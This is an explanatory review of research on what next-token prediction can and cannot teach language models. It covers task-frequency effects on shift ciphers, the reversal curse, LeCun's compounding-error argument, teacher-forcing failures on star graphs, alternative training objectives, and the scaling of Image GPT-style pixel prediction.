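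The probability of the answer still affected accuracy, which on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. Task frequency also mattered again when the tasks were harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used far more tokens on rare ciphers and second-letter acronyms than on the common versions of those tasks, even where its accuracy was the same. Once a model is good enough, measuring only accuracy can therefore miss an effect of task frequency.

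Later work on ciphers suggests that applying the rule is part of the difficulty. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method that writes better task instructions for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The improvement was greater on uncommon shifts, possibly because the new instructions explained how to wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other. Traces of the training data also appear when models choose their own examples. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) asked six models whether they knew the Caesar cipher, and four illustrated their answer with a shift of 3.

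### Familiar tasks under changed conditions

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that models did well on and changed one background assumption in each to make what they called counterfactual tasks. One task was addition in base 9, where 35 + 46 is 82 instead of 81, because a column carries over at nine and so 5 + 6 leaves 2 and carries 1. Other tasks used a version of the Python programming language that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, or a chess board with the knights and bishops swapped.

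A model might fail such a task because it ignored the changed assumption, so the researchers added an easy question to check for this, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, but it and the other three models still did consistently worse on the counterfactual tasks than on the familiar ones. Most scores were above chance.

The models also did better when the changed condition was more common. All of them added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rare. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it. With longer numbers, its accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases, as one would expect if it had partly memorised base-10 sums.

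Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the unfamiliar version of a task may be harder in itself. Base 11, for instance, has an extra digit, and a musician asked for a note from a well-known tune in an unusual key may have to recall it in the usual key and then convert it. People would probably also do worse in base 9 when hurried, though Wu and colleagues expect them to get it right with enough time. The models that did best on the familiar tasks also tended to do best on the changed ones, which the researchers took as a sign that some of the skill transfers. They concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

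*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave models a program that begins by swapping the names of two built-in functions. The models preferred the continuation that would be normal in other programs over the one that was correct after the swap.

Newer models follow changed conditions much better. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), the reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were almost perfect at predicting what a program would do after someone changed a value in it. They got less than half right when they first had to infer hidden values from the program's earlier result. That task requires more inference, so the low score may have nothing to do with unfamiliarity.

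*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models on open-ended "what if" questions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms govern the consequences. Long questions like these are hard for several reasons, so the results don't isolate the effect of a rare premise.

### Chollet on skill and novelty

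Chollet holds that doing well at any known task, even a rare one, shows only skill. In posts quoted in *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, he defines intelligence as the ability to pick up new skills efficiently in situations that neither evolution nor experience has prepared one for. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to driving on an existing road network and intelligence to building roads to new places. By this standard, a model that had practised all 25 shift ciphers would not show intelligence by scoring perfectly on them.

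Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the evidence against this low opinion of language models would be a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapts on the fly to a task that is truly new relative to its training data. When OpenAI's o3 did well on Chollet's first puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI, in late 2024, Chollet accepted that the model could handle novelty, and attributed this to its searching through possible chains of reasoning while it worked on each puzzle.

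The present position is therefore narrower than the remark about curve fitting. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, a conference talk, Chollet (2025) says that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". This claim is about pretraining, the prediction stage, and does not cover systems that learn or search during the test. In March 2026 Chollet launched ARC-AGI-3, which places AI agents in simple, unfamiliar environments. According to *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, in Fast Company Middle East, people could master it at the time, but most AI systems could not.

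The distinction is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as new. Hardly anyone outside the companies that build the leading models can search their training data, and a determined critic can describe almost any success as interpolation between training examples. Newly invented puzzles help because their exact content can't have been in the data, but they still share many elements with older puzzles.

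### The reversal curse

A model can also fail on a fact it has demonstrably learned. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and the description in the same order. The researchers then asked for each fact in both orders, using new wordings.

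| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In the reverse direction, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the same training set. Berglund and colleagues tried larger models, more data, and extra facts that appeared in both orders, but none of these helped.

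GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry for real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not identify him as her son. This evidence is more tentative because the researchers could not see GPT-4's training data.

The form of the loss shows why this can happen. Write $A$ for the name and $B$ for the description, and leave out the connecting words. When $A$ comes first, the loss on the sentence is

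$$L=-\log q(A)-\log q(B\mid A)$$

Answering the reverse question requires a high $q(A\mid B)$, the probability of the name after a prefix that contains the description. That quantity does not appear in $L$. A small training step of size $\eta$ can change it only through weights that both directions use:

$$\Delta\log q(A\mid B)\approx\eta\,\big[\nabla\log q(A)+\nabla\log q(B\mid A)\big]\cdot\nabla\log q(A\mid B)$$

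Each $\nabla$ is the change in the weights that would raise the quantity after it fastest. If the changes that help the forward direction are unrelated to those that help the reverse, the product is zero and the model learns nothing about the reverse. The loss on this sentence is equally low whether or not the model learns the reverse, so Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic".

An ideal predictor would still do better, because it would learn that writers vary their word order. Once "A is B" has appeared somewhere, "B is A" becomes more likely to appear elsewhere, so the predictor would raise the probability of the reverse after training on the forward version. Real text often states well-known facts in both orders, which hides the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) say in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists for obscure facts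 even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are stated only rarely. They greatly improved performance on reversals by also training the model on reversed text, with names kept intact.

The reversal curse also appears in a newer model than those in which Berglund and colleagues found it. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained Gemma-3 4B, a 2025 model from Google, on facts stated in one direction, along with many other facts stated in both. After ordinary next-token training, the model scored close to 0% on reversals. They then put a copy of each sentence, with some words hidden, before the complete sentence, so that the model had to work out the hidden words. Reversal accuracy on invented celebrities rose to 45.0%, but it fell back to zero when the name was never hidden.

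Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the network's internal activity for a fact was far from its activity for the reverse. A simple classifier could not distinguish the change in activity between a fact and its reverse from the change between a fact and an unrelated one. The extra training had apparently added a second entry for each fact without teaching the models the general rule that the relation works both ways.

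People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in humans as stark as this one.

### Replies from context and from scattered evidence

Models easily reverse facts stated in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4 can infer "B is A" perfectly well when the prompt includes "A is B". It therefore has the rule that identity works in both directions, but it can't apply that rule to facts stored in its weights when the prompt contains no cue for retrieving them.

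Models can also learn information that no single training document contains. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one. Without examples in the prompt or written reasoning, the model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and use this to answer further questions. Another model, trained only on the results of individual coin flips, could identify whether the coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of numbers $x$ and $f(x)$ could define the function and compute its inverse. The ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated structures.

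The inverse functions seem to contradict the reversal curse, since those models also saw the data in only one direction. A plausible difference is that a function such as "add 5" is a single rule behind many training examples, and a model that has found the rule can run it backwards. Nothing about the name Uriah Hawthorne suggests *Abyssal Melodies*, so the model can only store the pairing. The strong form of the frequency view predicts the reversal curse but does not adequately explain the Paris result.

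### Missing rules or unreliable use of them

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, returned to shift ciphers to test which form of the view is right. They had GPT-4 decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time, writing out each step. Its accuracy averaged 32% across all shifts, whereas without the written steps it was zero for most shifts. When they replaced the letters with numbers, so that the model did the same shifting by arithmetic, it was almost perfect, so it had the reasoning ability the cipher requires.

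If a model applies a rule unreliably, its accuracy should fall as the number of steps grows. Suppose it moves one place along the alphabet correctly 99% of the time. Decoding seven letters at a shift of 3 takes 21 moves, and all 21 succeed 81% of the time. A shift of 12 takes 84 moves, and all 84 succeed 43% of the time. A shift of 25 is easy again, because moving one place forward gives the same result as moving 25 back.

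GPT-4's accuracy had roughly this shape, falling with larger shifts and recovering between 20 and 25. But it jumped at 13, the shift that needs the most moves and is the most common online. Varying the probability of the answer made accuracy range from 26% to 70%. The model was evidently counting along the alphabet, with errors, while drawing on memory and favouring likely words. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns.

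Errors of this kind also occur on tasks that aren't rare. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) made easy tasks more tedious but not harder in kind, for example by having models count a word in a longer paragraph. Accuracy usually fell, partly because small errors built up and partly because the models started to guess. But we can't assume that a model is always applying a rule noisily. Controlled tests of step-by-step reasoning have found failures just outside the training data, and some models predict planetary orbits well using heuristics that don't amount to a law of gravity.

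The best models of late 2026 rarely fail outright on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and across the variants. Chance explains some of that drop, since four independent tries at 97% all succeed only 89% of the time. With several chances at each group, the same five models reached 100%, so they could do every kind of task, but not every time.

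The exam makes models look worse than they are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had got wrong in May or June 2026. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models improved significantly on it in the following months. Kelly and colleagues also contrast these lapses with AI's best results, including a gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals (a programming contest) and a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The contest's organisers write new problems each time, and nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so stored answers can't fully explain what today's systems can do, though their abilities don't come from next-token prediction alone.

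The exam also doesn't vary how common a task is, so it can't show that rarity causes the remaining errors. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, on questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A model that misreads the picture will get the count wrong even if it can count reliably. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

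## The view that the training objective itself is at fault

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time is still unreliable when an answer takes hundreds of steps. Some critics blame next-token prediction itself for this and other failures, but they make two complaints that are easy to confuse. The first is that mistakes accumulate during generation, when a model has to continue its own output. The second is that teacher forcing can keep a model from learning to solve a problem during training. A program that catches and undoes mistakes could fix the first problem but not the second, because it couldn't supply a plan that the model had never learned.

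### Compounding errors in generation

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, is the best-known advocate of the complaint about generation. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* contains his version of it. Each token a model produces has some probability of taking the text outside the set of reasonable answers. If that probability is always $e$, the errors are independent, and the text never gets back, then the chance of still having a reasonable answer after $n$ tokens is

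$$(1-e)^n$$

With $e=0.01$, the chance of a correct answer falls from 37% for 100 steps to 13% for 200, 0.7% for 500 and 0.004% for 1,000. For a 90% chance of a correct 1,000-token answer, the error rate would have to be about one in 10,000. LeCun was still making this argument in September 2025, when he said such models "cannot be made factual", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

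LeCun told Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption", but the argument doesn't need it. Let $e_t$ be the chance of an error at step $t$ when every earlier step was right. The chance that all $n$ steps are right is then exactly the product of the terms $1-e_t$, however the errors depend on each other. That product shrinks exponentially if $e_t$ stays above some fixed positive level. If $e_t$ falls as the text goes on, the product can stay high. With $e_t=0.01/t$, for example, the chance of 1,000 correct steps is 93%.

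Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, give a reason to expect such a fall. They cite measurements suggesting that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, such as factual claims and changes of topic. The other tokens become easier to predict as the context grows. If an answer has $k$ key tokens, its chance of being right is roughly

$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

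Suppose key tokens go wrong 1% of the time and the others almost never do. A 1,000-token answer with 20 key tokens is then right 82% of the time. But if key tokens always make up 9% of the text, accuracy still decays exponentially with length, to 40% at 1,000 tokens and 0.01% at 10,000. The reply therefore depends on the number of key tokens growing more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark.

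The other doubtful assumption is that mistakes are permanent. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes systems that check their own work. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step and, once wrong, corrects itself with probability 0.1 at each step. The share of steps at which it is not in error then levels off at $0.1/(0.1+0.01)$, or about 91%, however long the text gets.

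In real models, one mistake can make later ones more likely, but models can also recover from mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found the first effect in an experiment where models kept a running total, though thinking models largely did not show it. A system that could never recover would need an error rate below about one in 3,000 per step to match GPT-5's 2,100 steps even half the time.

What counts as an error also matters. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* objects that text can drift from the training distribution without becoming incoherent or false. Many wordings of an answer are acceptable, so the relevant $e$ is much smaller than the chance of departing from any one reference text.

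### How teacher forcing can prevent learning

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that the compounding argument assumes a model that predicts each next token well when the text so far is correct. A program that checks each step and backtracks could still get a good plan out of such a model. The paper introduces a simple task on which teacher forcing fails to produce a good next-token predictor.

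The task uses a star graph, which has several separate arms leading out from a central node. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, then gives the start (the central node) and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from start to goal. For example, if the arms are 7→44→9→63 and 7→12→31→58, the start is 7 and the goal is 63, then the answer is 7, 44, 9, 63. This is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because 63 comes after 9, 9 after 44, and 44 after 7.

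During training, the model sees the correct earlier part of the answer at every position:

| Node to predict | Part of the answer already visible | Easiest method |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 7 | Trace the path back from 63, since two edges leave 7 |
| 9 | 7, 44 | Look up the only edge that leaves 44 |
| 63 | 7, 44, 9 | Look up the edge that leaves 9, or copy the goal |

Only the first choice requires planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the look-up method for the later nodes the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. The model learns this method quickly, and the loss on the later nodes falls to almost zero. The model then learns nothing more from those nodes, although together they give the path it needs to find.

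The remaining loss is on the first choice, where guessing among five arms gives a loss of 2.32 bits. To do better, the model has to chain several backward look-ups, and if any one of them is wrong, the final answer is no better than a guess. Getting only one look-up right therefore doesn't reduce the loss, so the gradient gives the optimiser almost no direction. If the chain has four steps and the model could use any of ten operations at each, there are 10,000 combinations and only one works. With separate feedback on each step, the model would have to try at most 40 operations.

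Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 graphs of the same shape. The models reproduced the training answers perfectly, but on new graphs of that shape they were no more accurate than picking an arm at random, which is right about $1/d$ of the time on a graph with $d$ arms. The models failed even though these graphs came from the same distribution as the training data. Training some models for up to 500 passes through the data did not help.

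To check the explanation, the researchers started the models down a randomly chosen arm. In nearly every setting, the models followed it to the end almost 100% of the time, even when it did not lead to the goal. The error therefore came at the first step and didn't build up along the way.

They also tried two changes to the training. One, called teacherless training, replaced the visible part of the answer with identical dummy tokens, so the models had to predict the whole path from the prompt. The models usually failed to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they fit it and also solved new examples. In one such case, the model learned the later nodes first, as it would if it were working back from the goal. The other change reversed the answer, so that it ran from goal to start. Predicting each node then took only one look-up, and even models trained from scratch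 solved the task.

The reversed version still uses next-token prediction and teacher forcing, so the failure must also depend on the order in which the answer appears. Writing out the intermediate steps can also remove the difficulty. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical results showing that models can learn otherwise unlearnable tasks if the training text gives these steps before the answer. On a star graph, that would mean writing the backward path before the first move. Thinking models write intermediate steps before they answer, but much human writing leaves them out.

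Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar happens with stories, though they say this is hard to test. An author may decide on a backstory before writing the conflict it explains, while a model learns to fit each event to the events already on the page.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) re-examined the task and discussed its use as a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task. A follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), says that models of the usual design can represent the solution, but that it was still unknown whether they could learn it through teacher forcing.

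### Training on more than the next token

In multi-token prediction, the network has several output layers, and from the same internal state each predicts a token at a different distance ahead. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, write the probability of the next $k$ tokens as

$$P(x_{t+1},\dots,x_{t+k}\mid x_{\le t})=\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(x_{t+i}\mid h_t)$$

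where $h_t$ is the shared state. The loss rewards the model for having worked out later tokens before it sees the ones in between. But the formula treats the tokens as independent once $h_t$ is known. If a sentence could continue equally well with "New York" or "Los Angeles", the separate outputs would give "New Angeles" a probability of 25%.

In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the training text but kept the same network and objective. They copied a later piece of a text to an earlier point, between special markers, and trained on a mixture of altered and ordinary text. On a star graph, the training text might place node 9 immediately after the start node, followed by the normal path. Predicting 9 at that point requires looking ahead, and once 9 is known, finding 44 takes only one look-up.

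With ordinary training, accuracy on short graphs was 50% with two arms, 20% with five and 5% with twenty. Training on the altered text raised all three to 100%, even when the model wrote the path normally, without first stating a subgoal. When the two arms were twice as long, accuracy stayed at about 50% if the model wrote the path normally, and the best model reached 91% by first writing its own subgoal. On a step-by-step graph algorithm, one version of the method raised accuracy from 27% to 48% at the largest size reported, but slightly lowered it at one of the small sizes.

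*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a prediction about the model's own internal state to the training objective. A small extra network, trained alongside the transformer, takes the transformer's final hidden state $h_t$ and the actual next token, and predicts the next hidden state $h_{t+1}$. The errors also train the transformer, which pushes it towards states that make the next state predictable. The extra network isn't needed to generate text.

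Teoh and colleagues proved that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, $h_t$ is a belief state, meaning that it holds everything in the past that helps to predict the future. The proof follows from a chain:

$$h_t\rightarrow x_{t+1}\rightarrow h_{t+1}\rightarrow x_{t+2}\rightarrow\cdots$$

The hidden state $h_t$ gives the probabilities of the next token. The state and that token together give the next state, which gives the probabilities of the token after it, and so on. $h_t$ is therefore enough to generate the entire future with the right probabilities, without using the past again. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because a transformer can attend to earlier tokens at every step. Researchers have nevertheless found belief states in ordinary transformers too.

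The guarantee assumes perfect training, and it doesn't make the belief state compact, since a complete copy of the past would also qualify. Whether the states are compact in practice is a matter for experiment. Teoh and colleagues compared the methods on routes through Manhattan, on Countdown (puzzles that ask for a target number made from given numbers) and on ordinary text:

| Test | Next token only | Multi-token | Next-Latent |
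|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown puzzles solved | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Manhattan routes still valid after random detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Effective number of dimensions in hidden states, Manhattan | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |
| Average accuracy on eight language tests | 58.82% | 58.69% | 59.21% |
| Log loss on educational web text, nats per token | 2.35 | 2.40 | 2.39 |

The Countdown and Manhattan models with extra objectives predicted eight steps ahead, and the 1.3-billion-parameter language models predicted two. Most of the improvement on puzzles and routes came from predicting further ahead, since multi-token prediction did nearly as well as Next-Latent Prediction. The clearest advantage of Next-Latent Prediction was on star graphs, where it was the only method to solve close to 100% of all three shapes tested. It also did much better than multi-token prediction on Countdown when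 both predicted only one step ahead (54.8% against 39.2%).

The benefits were small on ordinary language, and both methods slightly worsened next-token prediction. But they made generation faster, because the model can draft several tokens and check them together. Next-Latent Prediction gave a speed-up of up to 3.3 times.

*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) independently tested Next-Latent Prediction on models trained on only 10 million words. It improved accuracy on five of seven language-understanding tasks after further training, and made the models better at accounting for how people read. Changing the network's design had a larger effect on grammar than Next-Latent Prediction did.

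### Predicting concepts

Other methods train the model to predict a larger unit as well as the next token. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) divided text into groups of four tokens and averaged the network's hidden states over each group. They call each average a concept, though it needn't correspond to an idea a person would recognise. The model predicts the next concept from earlier ones and uses that prediction to help choose the next tokens. Training combines the usual log loss with a penalty for inaccurate concept predictions.

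The method keeps its predictions within a learned vocabulary by cutting each concept into segments and building each predicted segment from a small set of standard vectors. In models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the largest ordinary model while using 76% of the training tokens. Adding it to an existing Llama model with 8 billion parameters raised the average score on four benchmarks by only 0.4 points.

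*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, September 2026) applied the method to a model with 8.9 billion parameters, trained on 5.73 trillion tokens, and compared it with OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on the same data. The new model reached OLMo's final loss after 51.3% of the tokens. After the first stage of training, its average score was 49.04, compared with 46.59 for OLMo, and it scored 45.26 against 39.27 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After a second stage on more carefully selected data, its lead in average score shrank from 2.45 points to 0.59, and it was slightly worse than OLMo at programming.

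The new model is also larger than OLMo, so the team trained an ordinary model of equal size for the first 200 billion tokens. The concept model used 85% of that model's computation, and its loss was close but no lower. It clearly beat an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation. The method therefore seems to reduce the computation needed for training, but there is no evidence yet that it produces a better model at a given size. Part of the saving came from the network's design, because adding the concept layers lowered the loss even without the concept objective.

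Zheng and Shani (2026), in *Conceptizer*, object that log loss rewards only the word that occurred, even if a synonym would have worked as well. They added a reward for the meaning and shared it among the possible wordings, using about 9,000 concepts built from synonyms. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters improved on knowledge and sentiment tasks but not noticeably on common sense. A model that fully minimized log loss would give each wording its true probability, so models can still learn synonyms without the added reward. But the training data may contain few examples of a rare synonym, and sharing the reward can help with that.

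### LeCun's case for abstract representations

LeCun wants a more radical change. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he argues that a system should not have to predict every detail of what it observes. For example, the gas law $PV=nRT$ predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without using the position and speed of every molecule. He says most science works this way, by finding a description that leaves out what nobody can predict.

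His proposed design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns an observation into an abstract representation, and a predictor predicts the representation of a missing or future part. The loss compares representations rather than pixels or words. If a video shows trees in the wind, the representation can include the trees and leave out the exact motion of each leaf. The main danger is collapse, in which the encoder produces the same output for every input and makes prediction trivial. Training needs an extra constraint to prevent this.

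LeCun also wants these systems to plan. The predictor would estimate the next state from the current state and a possible action, and the system would search for actions that lead to a goal. He told Fridman that, to answer a question posed in words, a system should adjust an abstract representation of its answer until it fits the question, and only then turn it into text. An ordinary language model uses a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is.

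LeCun concedes that predicting every detail is "not too much of a problem" in language, because a model can assign a probability to each of a finite number of words. For video, he says nobody knows how to represent a useful distribution over all possible frames. That claim is too strong if he means any distribution at all, since pixel-by-pixel models define one through the chain rule. His point about usefulness is stronger, because these models have to make an enormous number of predictions, many of them about details from which they learn little about how objects move.

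The best evidence for JEPA also comes from video. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move objects it had never seen before, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) acknowledges that objectives of this kind have been hard to design for language. Teoh and colleagues note that its method relies on hand-picked pairs of text and code, so it doesn't extend to ordinary text. Next-Latent and Next Concept Prediction work on ordinary text, but both keep the next-token loss, so they support adding predictions of internal representations, not LeCun's proposal to stop predicting tokens.

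### The record of ordinary next-token models

Defenders of next-token prediction reply that it keeps working. In a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind said he saw no sign of saturation, and that models could solve Olympiad mathematics problems that were not in their training data. Transformer's survey of the rival approaches also found little hard evidence that scaling would soon stop working.

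Ordinary models also compute information about tokens beyond the next one. Wyatt and colleagues describe an experiment on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in which simple probes of its middle layers could predict two or three tokens ahead. This is weak evidence of planning, because many short phrases are predictable from their first word. Solving a star graph requires a model to find a distant node and use it to choose the first step. GPT-2 failed at this even though it had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text.

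LeCun also responds to the record of recent systems by saying that those that generate many candidate answers and use another network to choose among them are "no longer pure LLMs". That protects his claim about pure next-token models, but we can no longer predict much from it about what leading systems can do. Their success is not a clean test of next-token prediction either, because DeepSeek-V3's training included multi-token prediction, and reinforcement learning rewards a good first step based on the outcome it leads to.

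## What predicting the next pixel teaches

LeCun's objection to predicting every detail applies most strongly to pixels. At 3 bits per colour value, a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels takes about 9,200 bits to describe, while stating which of 1,000 kinds of object it shows takes at most 10. Knowing the kind of object in advance would therefore save even a perfect predictor at most 10 bits on average, or about a thousandth of the total loss. Most of the loss comes from exact shades and textures. The best guess for a pixel is often a colour close to its neighbour's, and a model can make that guess without recognising anything.

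Van den Oord and colleagues built two kinds of pixel predictor in 2016. PixelRNN processes the image in order and keeps a memory of what came before, so its best version can use every earlier pixel. PixelCNN uses a window of limited size, with later pixels masked. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), PixelRNN tended to do better, and later networks of this family lowered the loss from 3.00 bits per colour value to 2.92 and then 2.85. Over a whole CIFAR-10 picture, the total drop is about 460 bits. CIFAR-10 has only ten categories, so knowing the category could account for at most 3.3 of those bits. A falling pixel loss is therefore poor evidence that a network can tell a cat from a lorry, and researchers have to test for that separately.

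### Image GPT

In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), Chen, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network almost identical to the language model GPT-2 to predict the pixels of photographs one at a time, row by row. They first shrank the photographs to between 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels, because the memory a transformer needs grows with the square of the sequence length. They also replaced the three colour values of each pixel with one of 512 standard colours, which cut the sequence to a third of its length. The network had to learn from the data that images are two-dimensional, for example that in a picture 32 pixels wide, pixel 33 lies directly below pixel 1.

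To measure what the network had learned, the researchers froze its weights, gave it labelled pictures, and averaged the activations of one layer over all the pixel positions. They then trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the category from these averages. The probe can only compute weighted sums, so a high score means that the network's activations already largely separate the categories.

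With a model of 1.4 billion parameters, the probe classified 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. SimCLR, a leading method that also trained without labels, scored 95.3%, and a standard network trained on labelled photographs scored 94%. On ImageNet, a harder collection with 1,000 categories, the low resolution hurt accuracy. The best result was 72.0%, from a model with 6.8 billion parameters and a probe that combined five layers. SimCLR reached 76.5% with about an eighteenth of the parameters.

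Chen and colleagues also trained a whole network to classify ImageNet pictures. It reached 72.6% accuracy when it started from weights learned by pixel prediction, compared with 53.2% when it started from random weights. So a network learns about objects by predicting pixels, even though objects account for so little of the loss.

The features in Image GPT improved up to about the middle of the network and then got worse. On CIFAR-10, a probe on the final layer was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than one on the best layer. In a network trained to classify, the features usually keep improving up to the last layers, since those layers produce the category. Chen and colleagues suggest that Image GPT works in two phases. In the earlier layers, each position gathers information from the rest of the visible image and builds a general description of it. The later layers turn that description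 into a prediction for one pixel, and the category becomes harder for the probe to read.

Probe accuracy rose as the pixel loss fell during training. But larger models had better features than smaller ones even at the same loss, so the loss alone did not determine what a model had learned. In its announcement, *Image GPT*, OpenAI said that the model "appears to understand" the appearance and category of objects. The probe supports the weaker claim that the category is easy to read from the activations, but it can't establish that the network uses the category when it predicts a pixel.

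### How much data and compute pixels need

In November 2025, Yan and colleagues released a study of how pixel prediction scales, which was published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their main experiments used 32-by-32-pixel images from a collection of 300 million photographs, and each training run used up to 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations.

Yan and colleagues looked for the best model size for each compute budget. Training takes about six operations per parameter per pixel, so with the largest budget a model of 100 million parameters can train on about 114 million pictures, while a model of a billion parameters can train on only 11 million. A model that is too small can't make full use of the pictures, and one that is too large trains on too few of them, so plotting the loss against model size at a fixed budget gives a U-shaped curve. They trained seven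 models at each of five budgets, fitted a parabola to each set, and took the model size at its lowest point as the best.

They then fitted a power law through the five lowest points. If $C$ is the training compute, the best number of parameters $N$ and the best number of training pixels $D$ grow as

$$N\propto C^{0.55},\qquad D\propto C^{0.45}$$

Next-pixel prediction follows scaling laws much as text prediction does, but it needs far more data per parameter. The best setup used over 400 pixels per parameter, compared with about 20 tokens per parameter for text. At those ratios, a model with 77 million parameters would need about 31 billion pixels, or 30 million small pictures, while a language model of the same size would need 1.5 billion tokens. With 100 times the compute, the best pixel model is about 13 times as large and trains on about 8 times as much data.

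Yan and colleagues attribute this to how little a single pixel means. The word "cat" implies fur, whiskers and meowing, but a grey pixel could belong to a cat, a car or the sky. In Shannon's sense, a pixel still carries more information than a typical text token. It takes about 9 bits to describe, at 3 bits for each of its three colour values, while a good language model needs about 3 bits for a token. But few of the pixel's bits relate to what is in the picture.

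### Recognising images and generating them

The researchers repeated the whole procedure with two other measures in place of the loss, the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet and the quality of completed pictures. To measure picture quality, they gave the model the top half of a photograph, let it generate the bottom half pixel by pixel, and computed the Fréchet distance, which is how far the features of the completed pictures were, as a group, from those of real ones. A lower distance is better.

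The best setups for the two tasks were different. At 32 by 32 pixels, Yan and colleagues projected these for larger budgets:

| Operations | Best for classifying | Best for completing pictures | Ratio of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 3.4 billion parameters, 0.58 billion images | 1.1 billion parameters, 1.47 billion images | 2.5 |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 11.6 billion parameters, 1.4 billion images | 3.3 billion parameters, 4.92 billion images | 3.5 |
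| 10<sup>24</sup> | 39.6 billion parameters, 4.1 billion images | 9.9 billion parameters, 16.4 billion images | 4.0 |

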